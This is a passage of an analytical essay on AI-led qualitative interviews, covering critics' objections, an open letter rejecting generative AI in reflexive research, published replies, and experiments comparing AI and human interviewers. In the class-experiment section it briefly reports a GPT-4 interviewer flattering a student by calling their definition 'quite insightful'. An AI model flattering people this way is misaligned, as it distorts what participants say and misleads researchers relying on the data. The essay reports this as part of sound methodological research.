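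Tone and manner raise a similar difficulty. Claude missed them because its interviews were typed, and a human interviewer using the same chat window would have missed them too. Some AI interviewers work by voice, but their ability to detect emotion is still limited. The critics' argument is stronger when they compare Claude with an in-person interviewer, which is mostly what they have in mind.

### Predictions and definitions

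Several of the critics' claims are predictions. They think an interviewer with no standpoint of its own may ask questions mechanically and produce flat interviews with little context, and that people may answer differently if they sense no clear perspective behind the questions. Researchers can test these predictions by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI interviewer and comparing what they say, and some have begun to. The critics also think research seems less trustworthy when readers can't take stock of the researcher's assumptions. Researchers could test this by showing people the same findings with and without a reflexive statement.

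Individual reactions are weak evidence of how good the interviews were. One participant in the public study wrote in *anthropic research subject #80,508* that its results were "about what you'd expect", but shallow interviews and good interviews with people whose hopes are ordinary would both produce unsurprising results.

The example about debt is a prediction too, but it compares two human interviewers, one who grew up poor and one who didn't, so it doesn't show how Claude would compare with either. Someone ashamed of a debt might prefer to tell the interviewer who grew up poor, but might prefer a machine to both. Participants in an AI-led interview study summarised by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2025) described the interview as "not judgemental". And if the critics' worry is that participants will share less with Claude, they are judging an interview by how much it gets out of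 people, which is the "vessel of answers" view they reject elsewhere in the same article.

The critics also make claims that no experiment could test. They write that interviewing relies on "shared human experiences that make mutual understanding possible". Suppose experts read a set of transcripts, half from Claude and half from a gifted human interviewer, and could not tell which were which. The critics could still say that only half came from qualitative inquiry, because only the human interviewer had understood anybody. They would then be defining the word "inquiry" rather than predicting anything about the transcripts.

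The definition of qualitative research can be worth defending, because someone who reads that a company has conducted a qualitative study may reasonably expect that a person tried to understand the participants. Cotter's later comment suggests that this concern was a large part of the motive, since she told Penn State that qualitative researchers meet the same misunderstanding in media coverage and among colleagues. But if the dispute is about the word, Anthropic could stop calling the study qualitative, give up its claim to a record, and keep all its findings.

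The critics' wording makes it hard to tell how much they are claiming. They say that qualitative inquiry "requires" human capacities, but most of their reasons are about what helps. Having things in common with participants "can be critical". Interviewing "often helps" researchers develop empathy, and empathy "can help ensure" that the work is ethical. These reasons suggest that an interviewer without such capacities will often do worse, but they don't show that it can't do the work. A tired graduate student who has nothing in common with the teachers and no curiosity about her own assumptions will conduct poor interviews, but most people would still call them qualitative interviews.

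The critics could reply that the student has the capacities and is failing to use them, while Claude has none to use. (Whether a model can monitor itself at all is an empirical question.) But an unused capacity does nothing for the teacher and leaves no trace in the transcript. The critics seem to hold both that empathy matters because of what it does for an interview and that it matters even when it has no effect. On the first view, an interviewer that achieved the same effects by other means ought to count. On the second, the requirement is part of the definition.

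### The researchers who were not in the conversation

The second premise is also unclear about who needs to have these capacities. The critics apply it to the interviewer, but Anthropic's researchers set the goals, edited the guide and interpreted the results, and they conceded that their own perspectives shaped the analysis. After the public study, Anthropic's team described being moved and challenged by what people had told Claude, and said that so much human experience "knocks you sideways". They also said they were "in the early stages of learning how to do" qualitative research at this scale. One could therefore argue that people gave the study a standpoint, some empathy and a little reflexivity, and that Claude didn't need any of these itself.

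The critics can fairly reply that those people were absent from the conversation. One woman told the interviewer that she had turned to Claude after her mother's death because she had "neither friends nor family to confide in". A human interviewer who hears this has to decide immediately whether to go on, change the subject, or put the study aside and ask how she is coping. Anthropic's researchers analysed the interviews afterwards, with identifying details removed, when nobody could ask her anything more. Their empathy could not affect how the interview went, and neither could their standpoint, except where they had written it into the instructions. If Kvale was right that much of the interpreting should happen while the participant can still correct it, only Claude was in a position to do that in these interviews.

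This reply works better against the interviews than against the study as a whole. Researchers often interpret material they had no part in producing. Historians interpret letters, and Cotter and colleagues themselves count existing text, images and video as qualitative data. A sociologist could closely read 40 of the transcripts Anthropic released, explain her own standpoint and try to work out what AI means to those people. Almost anyone would call this qualitative inquiry, even though a machine asked the questions.

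So one can accept the critics' conclusion about the tool and still think that a study using it can be qualitative. Whether Anthropic's public study was qualitative depends on how much of the interpreting its researchers did themselves rather than leaving it to Claude.

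## Researchers who reject AI in interpretive work, and those who give it a limited role

Cotter, De and Kumar accept that AI tools can support social science, but some of their colleagues want no AI at all in interpretive work. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) published an open letter in the journal Qualitative Inquiry, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, which 419 researchers from 32 countries signed. Generative AI means AI that produces text, images or sound, which includes Claude. Other researchers, mostly economists, political scientists and computer scientists, build AI interviewers but expect less of them than Anthropic does.

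### The case for refusal

Two of the letter's five lead authors, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, developed reflexive thematic analysis, a widely used way of interpreting interviews. The researcher reads the transcripts many times, labels passages, groups the labels into themes, and keeps revising both. In some other kinds of thematic analysis, two people label the same passages separately, and agreement between them is a sign of quality. Braun and Clarke don't want that check because they think a researcher draws on her own history and training to create themes from the material, so a second researcher with a different history may well create different ones.

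The best argument for keeping AI out of even the first round of coding, which looks like clerical work, is that a researcher can learn what to look for by rereading and relabeling the transcripts herself. For example, she might first apply the label "guilt" to the teacher who felt guilty about letting AI write comments on essays. On the third reading, she notices that the guilt began when a father thanked the teacher, so she changes the label to "unearned thanks" and goes back through the other transcripts looking for thanks instead of guilt. If a model had given her the better label at the start, she might never have done the reading that made her look for it elsewhere.

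Glessmer (2026), an academic who welcomed the letter, summarises the signatories' three reasons in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*. The signatories argue that generative AI can't make meaning, that qualitative research needs human researchers, and that the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content. They concede that the third reason is more ethical than methodological, but they call the three "interconnected", which makes sense because harm is harder to excuse if the tool can't do the job.

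The second reason doesn't depend on the first, so better models wouldn't answer it. Even if a future model understood what the teacher meant, someone could still hold that when people tell researchers about their lives, another person ought to listen and interpret.

### How far the letter reaches

The letter's signatories reject more uses of AI than Cotter and colleagues do in the Penn State article. Cotter and colleagues object to a machine conducting the interview and to calling the result qualitative inquiry. The signatories would also object if a person conducted every interview and then asked Claude to suggest a few labels. They call generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", as quoted by Goh (2026), a critic of the letter, in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. Cotter and colleagues base their case on what interviewing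 requires, and make no argument comparable to the letter's about environmental damage or working conditions.

But the letter covers fewer kinds of research. Its signatories reject AI for "Big Q" work, meaning research that is qualitative in its values as well as its techniques. A study that only counts how many people mention stigma is not Big Q work. A reader who commented on Goh's article said the signatories never tell researchers not to use AI for qualitative research in general. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, reads the letter more broadly, quoting its sentence "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice", which is not limited to Big Q work. On the narrow reading, the letter's methodological objections may not apply to Anthropic's public study, because Anthropic never claimed to be doing reflexive analysis.

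The letter is mainly about analysis, but two other works from 2025 apply similar reasoning closer to the interview. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship*, in Business & Society, argues that placing a generative model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions under which sound knowledge can emerge. In *Qualitative Inquiry in the era of artificial intelligence*, Brailas and Katerelos (2025) ask what would change if researchers stopped rushing to feed transcripts to machines and attended to "the living moment of data production itself", which they describe as an act of presence and co-creation that no algorithm can replicate. A researcher who accepts this would turn down Anthropic's tool even if she planned to read every transcript herself.

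### The published replies

Susanne Friese, who works on methods for AI-assisted analysis, gave the first public reply within two weeks. She argued that researchers have never made meaning in isolation, since they write memos, use software and talk to colleagues, and that help from AI differs from these only in degree. Lumivero (2025), which sells software for qualitative analysis, summarises her reply in an article it has since updated. Friese doesn't dispute the environmental and labour harms, but she thinks that one researcher's abstention is largely symbolic and that campaigning for regulation and for disclosure of energy and water use would do more good. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) warn in a later reply, *Beyond Binary Positions*, that rejecting the technology entirely could cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere.

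De Paoli replied with an experiment. Jowsey's team had earlier given Microsoft's Copilot chatbot five published sets of interviews and asked for a thematic analysis of each. One set came from a 2020 study of 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners. Copilot produced themes for the parents but none for the practitioners, and it invented seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli blamed the team's procedure of sending all the interviews at once and requesting every phase of the analysis in a single prompt. He gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, one interview at a time, then used separate prompts to merge duplicate labels and group them into themes.

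De Paoli got eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners, and most of the original study's themes had at least a rough counterpart among them. The two exceptions were connection through shared understanding and trauma, which appeared only when he analysed both groups together. He matched the themes himself, mostly by their names, which is a lenient test. Still, Copilot's failure now looks like poor evidence about what language models can do when researchers use them carefully.

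The experiment doesn't address the letter's objection, and De Paoli more or less acknowledges this by calling the objection "metaphysical". He would rather ask whether an analysis done with a model comes close enough to a human analyst's. The mathematician Alan Turing made a similar change in 1950, when he replaced "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. For the signatories, accepting De Paoli's question would mean giving up their argument, because reflexive analysis has no correct result to come close to.

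Goh's argument has the same difficulty. He founded AILYZE, which sells an AI platform for qualitative research, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He cites a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions in which AI agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. The reader who defended the letter replied that anyone who treats agreement between coders as the measure of quality doesn't know what reflexive thematic analysis is.

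Goh's better example comes from the other 4%. The AI counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, where the human analysts had dismissed it. The researchers then had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning, and decided that they had been wrong about the anecdote. Goh concludes that "reflexivity is not something AI must possess but something it can provoke". That answers the signatories on their own ground, because the researchers ended up examining their own assumptions. (He also suggests that they are defending their professional identity. Perhaps some are, but that wouldn't make them wrong.)

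Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' worries about meaning, bias and environmental harm, but argues that these do not justify a complete ban. Greenhalgh would separate AI-led analysis from human-led analysis, and ask who has the authority to decide what the material means. Another reply, *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, suggests that researchers use models to find cases that contradict their interpretation.

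That use is the hardest for the signatories to rule out. A researcher could code all 40 of her interviews with teachers by hand, settle on "unearned thanks" as a theme, and only then ask a model for passages that don't fit. She has already done all the reading the method requires. The model's suggestions might still pull her towards commonplace interpretations, but a colleague's might too, and she can reject either. If she is wrong to use the model, it is probably because of the harm to workers and the environment, which would be an equal objection to asking a model to draft an email. The signatories have a strong case against having a model do the coding, but a much weaker one for rejecting AI in "all phases".

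### A better survey

Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel, of the London School of Economics, built the AI interviewer that participants described as "not judgemental". An economist who wants to know why people vote as they do would normally send out a questionnaire with tick boxes and perhaps a text box. An AI interviewer is useful to that economist if people tell it more than they would write in the text box, at a similar price, even if it doesn't match what a sociologist could learn by spending a term in a school.

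According to Times Higher Education's *AI chatbot can conduct research interviews on unprecedented scale* (2024), Jaravel expected the chatbot to transform how economists and political scientists do surveys. He thought later versions would come closer to qualitative interviewing, but said "that's not the primary goal". The article adds that anthropologists and sociologists, who tend to hold very long interviews with few people, might not adopt it immediately. The reported cost is £3 to £4 per participant.

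In Social Science Space, Geiecke and Jaravel give an example of what a survey could gain from using a chatbot. They had theirs ask people what makes life meaningful, and participants mentioned caring for pets about as often as religion and spirituality. Someone writing a list of tick boxes would surely have thought of religion but might have left out pets.

They describe their tool in more ambitious terms than their modest purpose suggests. They call it a platform for "large-scale qualitative interviews" and a bridge between rich qualitative data and statistical power, which is close to how Anthropic advertises its own tool. They also credit the chatbot with "cognitive empathy", meaning that it uses follow-up questions to try to understand a person's view as that person does. The Penn State critics use "empathy" to mean a felt connection, so a chatbot could have cognitive empathy and still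 lack what these critics require.

In *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?*, a summary of an experiment with 399 people, Cuevas Villalba (2024) favored calling such tools augmented surveys. Each participant talked to one of three chatbots about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. One chatbot asked only fixed questions, and the other two used language models to respond to answers. Participants liked the chatbots better than ordinary surveys but said they would prefer a human interviewer. No human interviewed anyone in the experiment, so participants were comparing the chatbot with an interview they remembered or imagined. The evidence that chatbots can improve on surveys is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are worse than human interviewers.

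The experimenters also learned by accident that calling a chatbot an "AI interviewer" can lead people to expect more of it. Their closing questionnaire used that name, and several people who had been given only fixed questions were annoyed that the chatbot didn't seem intelligent. Anthropic took a similar risk with readers when it called its tool an interviewer and its results a qualitative study.

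In Copenhagen, Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026) built limits on the model's role into their platform, *AInterviewer*. Researchers write the main questions, and the program asks them word for word unless the researchers choose to let the model reword them to fit the conversation. The language model writes the probes. Before each main question, the program checks whether the participant has already answered it, and after each probe it checks whether to ask another or move on.

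The main reason for this design is to make interviews comparable. If Anthropic had fixed the wording of its main questions in this way, readers would at least know that everyone had answered the same ones. The Copenhagen group also want researchers to run the model on their own computers, so that confidential answers stay in-house and other teams can repeat a study with the same model. They describe their early results as "by no means indicating that it can replace expert human interviewers".

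Market researchers have come to a similar view for practical reasons. Lumivero recounts a test by Melanie Cartwright of Sago, a market research company, who used an AI moderator across 2,400 surveys. The work took only two weeks from start to report, but staff had to spot-check transcripts and readjust a fraud filter that had thrown out genuine answers. People still made the important decisions, but before and after the interviews instead of during them.

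### What the profession is doing

Few researchers have taken a public position as firm as the letter's. The closest thing to a count of researchers' views is a 2026 survey by Lumivero, which makes NVivo, a program for analysing interviews and other qualitative material. In the survey, 57% of researchers said they used AI regularly or occasionally, 87% worried about accuracy and invented content, and 61% checked AI output against the original material by hand.

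In its article, Lumivero gives no sample size and doesn't explain how it found its respondents. If many were NVivo customers, they may be more comfortable with software than other qualitative researchers. A survey of people who use AI but don't trust it is also good advertising for the AI version of NVivo that Lumivero launched in September 2026, in which the AI suggests steps and the researcher approves them.

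The 57% might still be too low. Silvana di Gregorio, who wrote the article, interviewed researchers about AI in 2026, and one told her that others were using it more than they admitted. Researchers who use AI don't necessarily disagree with the letter, since someone can use it to search the literature and still refuse to let it code an interview.

Murray (2026), a senior editor at the management journal Organization Science, published an editorial on 26 October titled *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI: Considerations, Critiques, and Craft*. The journal already had an AI task force. Its chair and Murray were among the editors who wrote a letter in April (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), with technical support from Pangram, a company whose software detects AI-written text. The editors probably have to think about AI as a writer of papers as well as a research tool.

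### Where the four positions part

Anthropic, the Penn State critics, the signatories and the builders of augmented surveys disagree most sharply about follow-up questions. Anthropic values its tool mainly for asking them. The Copenhagen group also trusts a model to ask them, but the Penn State critics think they are the part of an interview that most needs a person. Evidence that a model asks good follow-up questions might reassure the Penn State critics on this point, but it wouldn't persuade Brailas and Katerelos, who care about the presence of another person.

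Geiecke and Jaravel report that people felt freer to discuss politics with a chatbot, which they didn't expect to judge them. The Penn State critics worry that people will share less with a machine, and Anthropic has conceded only that using one could affect what people say. The signatories don't need to settle this question, because franker answers wouldn't make a model better at interpreting them.

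Self-examination is harder to compare because people use the word "reflexivity" for different things. De Paoli uses it for explaining that he reused his own scripts because he knew them, and that he chose settings that keep a model's output stable. The Copenhagen platform serves a similar purpose by letting researchers share the exact configuration of a study. The Penn State critics and the signatories would welcome this openness but would also want to know what sort of person was asking the questions and how that affected what she heard, a subject Anthropic has said little about.

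The signatories want a person to interpret the data from the first label onwards. The Penn State critics want human interpretation to start earlier, during the interview, so they care who conducts it. Anthropic divides the work between Claude and its researchers. The builders of augmented surveys don't share a view on this. In 2024, Jaravel was already looking into having AI analyse the answers, since a large study can produce millions of sentences. A researcher who gives AI a limited role in the interview may therefore still give it a large one in the analysis.

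## Whether an AI interviewer draws out answers as well as a person

To compare an AI interviewer with a person, researchers must first decide what makes a good interview, and qualitative researchers have never agreed on how to measure that. Several recent studies take their criteria from *Qualitative Literacy*, a 2022 book in which the sociologists Mario Luis Small and Jessica Calarco tried to write down what experienced fieldworkers tacitly look for in each other's work. The sociologist Iddo Tavory disputed these criteria a year later, but they are the closest the field has to a common standard.

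One of the criteria is exposure, the time a researcher spends with the people she studies. Small and Calarco think exposure is necessary for good research but not sufficient. Another criterion is cognitive empathy, which means understanding participants as they understand themselves. Nobody can assess this from a transcript, because the understanding is in the researcher's head. So the people who run these comparisons usually score the answers for qualities that would help a researcher understand participants this way.

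The most common of these is specificity, which is how much concrete detail an answer gives about particular experiences. Coders typically score it from 1 (very vague) to 5 (very specific) and use a similar scale for relevance, which is whether the answer addresses the question. If the schoolteacher says that AI raises difficult questions for her profession, her answer is relevant but vague, and might get a 2 for specificity. Her story about the father who thanked her at the parents' evening would get a 4 or 5.

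Counting characters is easier than scoring answers, and many studies use length as a sign of how much people reveal or how deeply they answer, but it is a poor sign of either. "He thanked me for something I hadn't written" is 44 characters long and would be more useful to the researcher than a page on the ethics of automation. Length also depends on how many questions the interviewer asks and whether people type or talk.

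More elaborate word statistics can mislead too. Liu and Yu (2025), in *MimiTalk*, compared 121 interviews by an AI interviewer they had built, which ran partly on Claude models, with 1,271 interviews by people. The human interviews came from MediaSum, a collection of broadcast news interviews, so the interviewers were mostly journalists working for an audience under time limits. The AI's interviewees used a more varied vocabulary, which Liu and Yu took as a sign of richer information. After adjusting for interview length and topic, Liu and Yu found that the AI's interviewees used a less varied vocabulary, and described this as "more focused responses". If more variety and less variety both count in the AI's favour, the measure can't show which interviewer did better. In a separate study with ten academics, Liu and Yu concluded that human interviewers captured cultural context and emotion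 better.

### Forty-one students in Copenhagen

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, October 2026) is the most careful comparison so far. The researchers randomly assigned university students in Copenhagen to a human or an AI interviewer. The analysis covers 41 students, 20 interviewed by the AI and 21 by one of two people.

The students all typed into the same chat window, on campus, and the human interviewers typed from the room next door. The AI and the human interviewers used the same guide, which asked about a time when the student had needed help with their studies and got it, then about a time when they had needed help and not asked. Each part had six open questions with suggested probes. All the interviewers, including the AI, also had the same general instructions, such as to ask for more detail, ask one question at a time and avoid leading the student.

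The AI took about 3 seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. The typical interview lasted just under half an hour in both groups, so the AI asked more questions, 31 on average compared with 14. Students wrote 3,244 characters in total for the AI and 1,968 for the human interviewers.

Participants wrote more in total for the AI, but more per answer for the human interviewers, 150 characters compared with 112. The difference per answer could be due to chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made. The AI's lead in total length also depends partly on how many probes the researchers allowed. Their guide allowed up to 44 questions if the AI used every permitted probe, which it did in 7 of its 20 interviews. If they had allowed half as many probes, the AI would have collected less text without being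 any worse at asking questions.

Two coders independently scored the quality of a sample of 395 answers. They didn't know which interviewer had asked the questions, though they might have guessed from the style. Answers were almost always on topic, with an average relevance of 4.9 in both groups. Specificity averaged 3.8 in the human interviews and 3.6 in the AI interviews.

### Why "no difference detected" doesn't mean "equal"

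The human interviewers' 0.2-point lead could be due to chance. Some students give vivid answers to anybody, and with about 20 in each group, a few more of them on one side could produce a gap that size. So the researchers calculated which true differences would be compatible with their data. Their best estimate was 0.16 of a point in favour of the human interviewers, which differs slightly from the gap between the averages because they calculated it from pairs of interviews. The range went from −0.71 to 0.36, with negative numbers meaning that the human interviewers did better.

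Zero lies inside that range, so the researchers can't say that either interviewer got more specific answers. But they can't say that the two did equally well either, because −0.71 is also inside the range. If that were the true figure, human interviewers would be getting answers most of the way up from "somewhat specific" to "mostly specific", an improvement many researchers would pay for. To halve the width of the range, the researchers would need roughly four times as many students, or about 160.

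The result for relevance is firmer, since the range was only −0.11 to 0.05 and any real difference is therefore tiny. However, almost every answer got the top score of 5, so the scale can separate on-topic answers from off-topic ones but not good answers from excellent ones.

The result for specificity looks a little worse for the AI when the first day of interviews is excluded. The AI malfunctioned that day, repeating questions and, in one interview, producing long passages unrelated to the topic. The researchers discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and repaired the system, but they kept the day's four human interviews, which had an average specificity of 3.21, compared with 3.88 for the later human interviews. When the researchers left out the whole day, the range moved to between −0.94 and 0.21, so the human interviewers could be ahead by almost a full point.

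The scoring might also have been unfair to the AI. The coders scored each answer separately, so a student who told a whole story in reply to one human question could get a 5. If the AI drew out the same story over three short answers, each might get only a 3 or 4, though together they contained just as much information. The researchers acknowledge that scoring answers one by one ignores how meaning builds up over a conversation.

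### How far the Copenhagen result reaches

The AI in this experiment was weak by current standards. Its model had 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), few enough for a university to run it on its own machines. Gårdhus and colleagues summarise the same experiment, with slightly different figures, in the paper on their AInterviewer platform, where they report that a much larger model has since written better probes. A company with a leading model could presumably do better still.

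The human interviewers weren't the best available either. They had learned interviewing through advanced coursework or research experience and had practised with the guide, as research assistants on large projects typically have.

The chat window probably held the human interviewers back more than it did the AI. They couldn't use their voices or faces, and they spent much of each interview typing. The guide also left out the friendly small talk that interviewers normally begin with and that tends to lead to longer, more detailed answers. The researchers expect that human interviewers would have a considerable advantage in building trust face to face.

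Finally, students knew from the start whether they would be talking to a person or a machine. They might have put in less effort for a machine or been more open with it, and the experiment can't separate these effects from the quality of the questions. This hardly matters for deciding whether to use an AI interviewer, because participants in a real study should also know, but it matters more for judging whether the AI asks good questions.

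### What sociologists thought of the transcripts

In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) asked trained interviewers to judge how well the study's AI interviewer did, rather than to score respondents' answers. They based the AI's instructions on Small and Calarco's principles, telling it to ask about real events, find out why people hold their views, and never suggest an answer.

In August 2024 they ran 20 typed interviews on seven topics, including careers, housing, climate change and what makes life meaningful. Sociology doctoral students from Harvard and the London School of Economics then graded the interviews, two students per transcript. The students compared the AI with what a human expert "could have achieved" with the same person in a text chat. A grade of 1 meant it did as well as the worst human expert, 3 an average one and 5 the best. The average grade was 2.95.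 The AI got one 1, thirteen each of 2, 3 and 4, and no 5s.

Geiecke and Jaravel had these graders compare each transcript with an interview by an imaginary expert, because the results of a comparison with a few real interviewers would depend on which ones they hired. That is a reasonable worry, but each grader had to imagine her own expert, and they don't seem to have imagined the same one. The two grades for a transcript had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would mean that the graders' marks rose and fell together exactly.

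In the summer of 2025 they added real people. Four doctoral students or recent graduates conducted interviews, some face to face and some by text chat, and the AI conducted others by text and by voice. Eight doctoral students in sociology graded the transcripts without being told which kind each was. They gave every transcript two grades, one comparing it with what an expert could have done in a text chat and the other with what an expert could have done face to face.

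| Who interviewed, and how | Average grade against an expert in a text chat | Average grade against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Person, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Person, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and could easily be off by 0.3, so the small gaps mean little. This time, four of the 17 grades for the AI's voice interviews were 5s when it was compared with an expert in a text chat, and two were 5s when it was compared with an expert face to face. The finding that AI never matched the best experts therefore applies to the typed interviews of 2024, and Geiecke and Jaravel's own later results no longer support it as a general rule.

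Human interviewers typing in a chat window got the lowest grades, and the human interviewers in Copenhagen had to work that way. If the graders were right, the AI in Copenhagen roughly matched human interviewers using the method that suits them least. In Geiecke and Jaravel's test, the AI interviewer, which was typed like Anthropic's, scored 2.8, compared with 3.6 for people interviewing in the same room.

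The graders only read transcripts, so they couldn't hear a participant's voice soften or see an interviewer nod. The Penn State critics might say the test omitted what they care about most, though if a nod encouraged someone to say more, the extra words would be in the transcript and the graders could credit the interviewer for them.

### The same principles with a weaker result

Cuevas and colleagues, whose experiment with three chatbots came up earlier, also used Small and Calarco's book, but they turned its criteria into scores for the answers. To score cognitive empathy, they checked whether each stretch of conversation revealed why the participant held a belief. To score palpability, they looked for a concrete example, such as something that had happened to the participant. They coded 39 of their 399 conversations by hand.

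About 87% of the coded stretches of the interviews were fully relevant and 82% were fully clear, but only 32% revealed the participant's reasons and 22% contained a concrete example. The two chatbots that used a language model did no better on these measures than the one that always asked "can you elaborate?" and "can you provide an example?", although participants enjoyed talking to them more.

The chatbots' questions were part of the reason. When one participant said that AI must not cause emotional harm, the chatbot asked what steps "should be taken" to prevent it. The participant replied with sensible rules for AI systems. A good human interviewer would probably have asked whether the participant had seen someone hurt this way, or why it mattered so much to them. The researchers had told the model to consider people's motives, but it kept asking for opinions about AI in general.

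They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old, and their topic was the values that AI systems should follow, on which few people have stories to tell. Geiecke and Jaravel, with a newer model and topics closer to daily life, got transcripts that sociologists considered about average for an expert. Either change could explain the better result. (In later work, Wuttke and colleagues cite the chatbot experiment as evidence that AI interviewers collect less rich material than experts do, though it had no human interviewers.)

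### Students who interviewed each other

Guven and colleagues call their experiment the first direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews, but Wuttke and colleagues had already compared the two in a university class on survey methods. They randomly assigned students to be interviewed about politics and democracy by a classmate or by a GPT-4 model from April 2024, with the same questions. Guven and colleagues adapted that study's scale for specificity. They also write that Geiecke and Jaravel's paper didn't compare AI-led with human-led interviews, although its July 2025 version contains the grades in the table above.

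Their claim probably holds in a narrower form. The Copenhagen experiment seems to have been the first to assign people at random while keeping every interview in the same chat window. In the class, the human interviews were spoken and most of the AI interviews were at least partly typed, so any difference could have come from the typing instead of the interviewer. The class also had only six human interviews and five AI ones, while the Copenhagen experiment had nearly four times as many interviews.

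The class experiment is still useful because coders checked every question against the interviewing rules. They counted 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human interview, but the kinds of violations differed. The student interviewers, who had heard a ten-minute talk on interviewing, often forgot to restate what the other person had said and sometimes suggested answers. The AI nearly always restated the answer, but it accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear reply. It also tended to flatter people, telling one student that their definition of politics was "quite insightful".

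Failing to follow up on surprising answers is a serious flaw in an interviewer, since those answers are the main reason to prefer an interview to a form. But the same AI had followed up well in earlier trials, before the researchers changed its instructions. In Copenhagen, a different AI often asked every follow-up it was allowed. How much an AI interviewer probes seems to depend heavily on its instructions and settings, so it is risky to judge the whole method by one tool.

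Answers to the AI averaged 52 words, compared with 33 for answers to classmates, and coders rated the two sets about equally specific and relevant. The AI average is hard to interpret because it comes from five interviews, so one talkative student can raise it a lot. It also combines spoken and typed answers, and the spoken ones were about three times as long. Only one student mostly spoke to the AI, because the recording kept failing for the others.

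### Compared with an ordinary survey

Researchers have much better evidence that AI follow-ups improve on a plain text box. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, tested this with 1,800 Americans. The journal *Survey Research Methods* published their paper, *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, in August 2026. They asked everyone about the country's most important problem, the economy, their main source of news and their job. One group got an ordinary questionnaire. In the second group, a chatbot could ask one follow-up per question, usually for more detail. In the third, it guessed which category an answer belonged to and asked the person to confirm.

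On the two opinion questions, people who were asked for more detail gave noticeably more specific answers and more often explained their reasons. The coders judged the answers without knowing which group they came from. The follow-ups made no clear difference to specificity on the factual questions, where someone who has named a news channel, for example, has little to add.

The extra words were not very original, though. Follow-ups didn't increase the researchers' measure of how far each person's choice of words differed from everyone else's. Someone who first wrote "inflation" might add that groceries and rent cost too much, which makes the answer more specific but gives the researcher little that other people hadn't already said. The chatbot used a version of GPT-3, an even older model than the one Cuevas and colleagues used. It also asked only one follow-up, in a text box, which is very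 different from a semi-structured interview.

When the chatbot told people which reason they had given for their view of the economy, 81% agreed with its reading. Human coders who read a sample of the same kind of answers agreed with it only 72% of the time. People also rarely said that none of the categories fitted (less than 5% of the time), whereas the coders said so for 10% to 40% of answers. The researchers think people tend to say yes to a polite summary. This matters for longer interviews too, because a yes to the kind of check that Kvale recommended, such as Claude's "Does that sound right?", is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is probably true when a person asks.

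Geiecke and Jaravel gave their AI more freedom to probe. In their study of what makes life meaningful, people interviewed by the AI wrote 142% more words than people who answered in text boxes, and sociologists thought the interviews gave a deeper understanding of people's views.

In 2025, Wuttke and colleagues used an AI to interview people in Germany about migration, then gave them a standard set of survey questions on the same subject. On a scale from 1 to 11, where 11 meant restricting immigration, supporters of the centre-left SPD averaged about 5 and supporters of the liberal FDP about 6.5. In the interviews, SPD supporters spent 19% of their remarks on social cohesion, compared with 9% for FDP supporters, who usually began with the labour market. A survey question about social cohesion couldn't have shown who would raise the subject unprompted.

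The interviews contained fewer personal stories than one might hope. Anecdotes made up only 9% to 11% of what people said in each party's group, while claims and judgements made up around half. Perhaps that is how people talk about migration. There were no human interviewers for comparison, so it is unclear whether a person would have heard more stories.

### Talking instead of typing

The German study also compared speech with typing by randomly assigning 1,039 people to talk to the AI, type, or choose between the two. The researchers could analyse only 571, partly because they couldn't match many interviews to the right survey and partly because people dropped out, especially when they had to talk. Spoken interviews averaged 609 words and typed ones 300. Typed answers got steadily shorter after about the tenth exchange, which suggests that people were getting tired.

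Speech may not be the only reason the spoken answers were twice as long, because the voice and text interviewers ran on different models, people could interrupt the voice interviewer, and those who disliked talking to a computer had often dropped out. Spoken answers had shorter sentences and simpler words, while people who typed seem to have composed theirs more carefully.

Longer answers don't contain proportionally more content. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 AI interviews in which people spoke, typed or could do either. Spoken interviews had more than three times as many words as typed ones (236% more) but only 28% more themes. The interviews ran on a platform from Glaut, a company that sells AI interviewing and would benefit from a finding that its product gets rich answers. Even so, the study is the clearest illustration of why character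 counts exaggerate the difference between two interviews.

Three more themes in an interview are still useful. Geiecke and Jaravel's graders also preferred the AI's voice interviews to its typed ones. Anthropic's participants could dictate their answers, but Claude could only write, so Anthropic may be learning less from its interviews than the technology allows. Letting Claude speak would be a simpler improvement than giving it the life experience that the Penn State critics think it needs.

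### Which of the critics' claims this tests

Cotter, De and Kumar predicted that an interviewer with no personal standpoint could produce flat interviews that lack context. The Copenhagen scores for specificity are the most direct test of this, but they are inconclusive. The AI's interviews averaged 3.6, which means that many answers had real detail, but the experiment could have missed even a large advantage for the human interviewers. The chatbots in the experiment by Cuevas and colleagues did get flat answers, though an old model and an abstract topic might explain that.

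The critics' worry about mechanical questions has more support. An AI is being mechanical when it asks as many follow-up questions as it is allowed, or asks for policy suggestions when it should ask about someone's life. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on AI voice interviewers, recommends them mainly for studies in which follow-up questions are not pivotal and emotion is not central. Anthropic, however, wants its tool chiefly for the follow-up questions. But Claude's second attempt to find out what the austegard.com interviewee feared was a better follow-up than most of the examples in these studies, and it came from a newer model.

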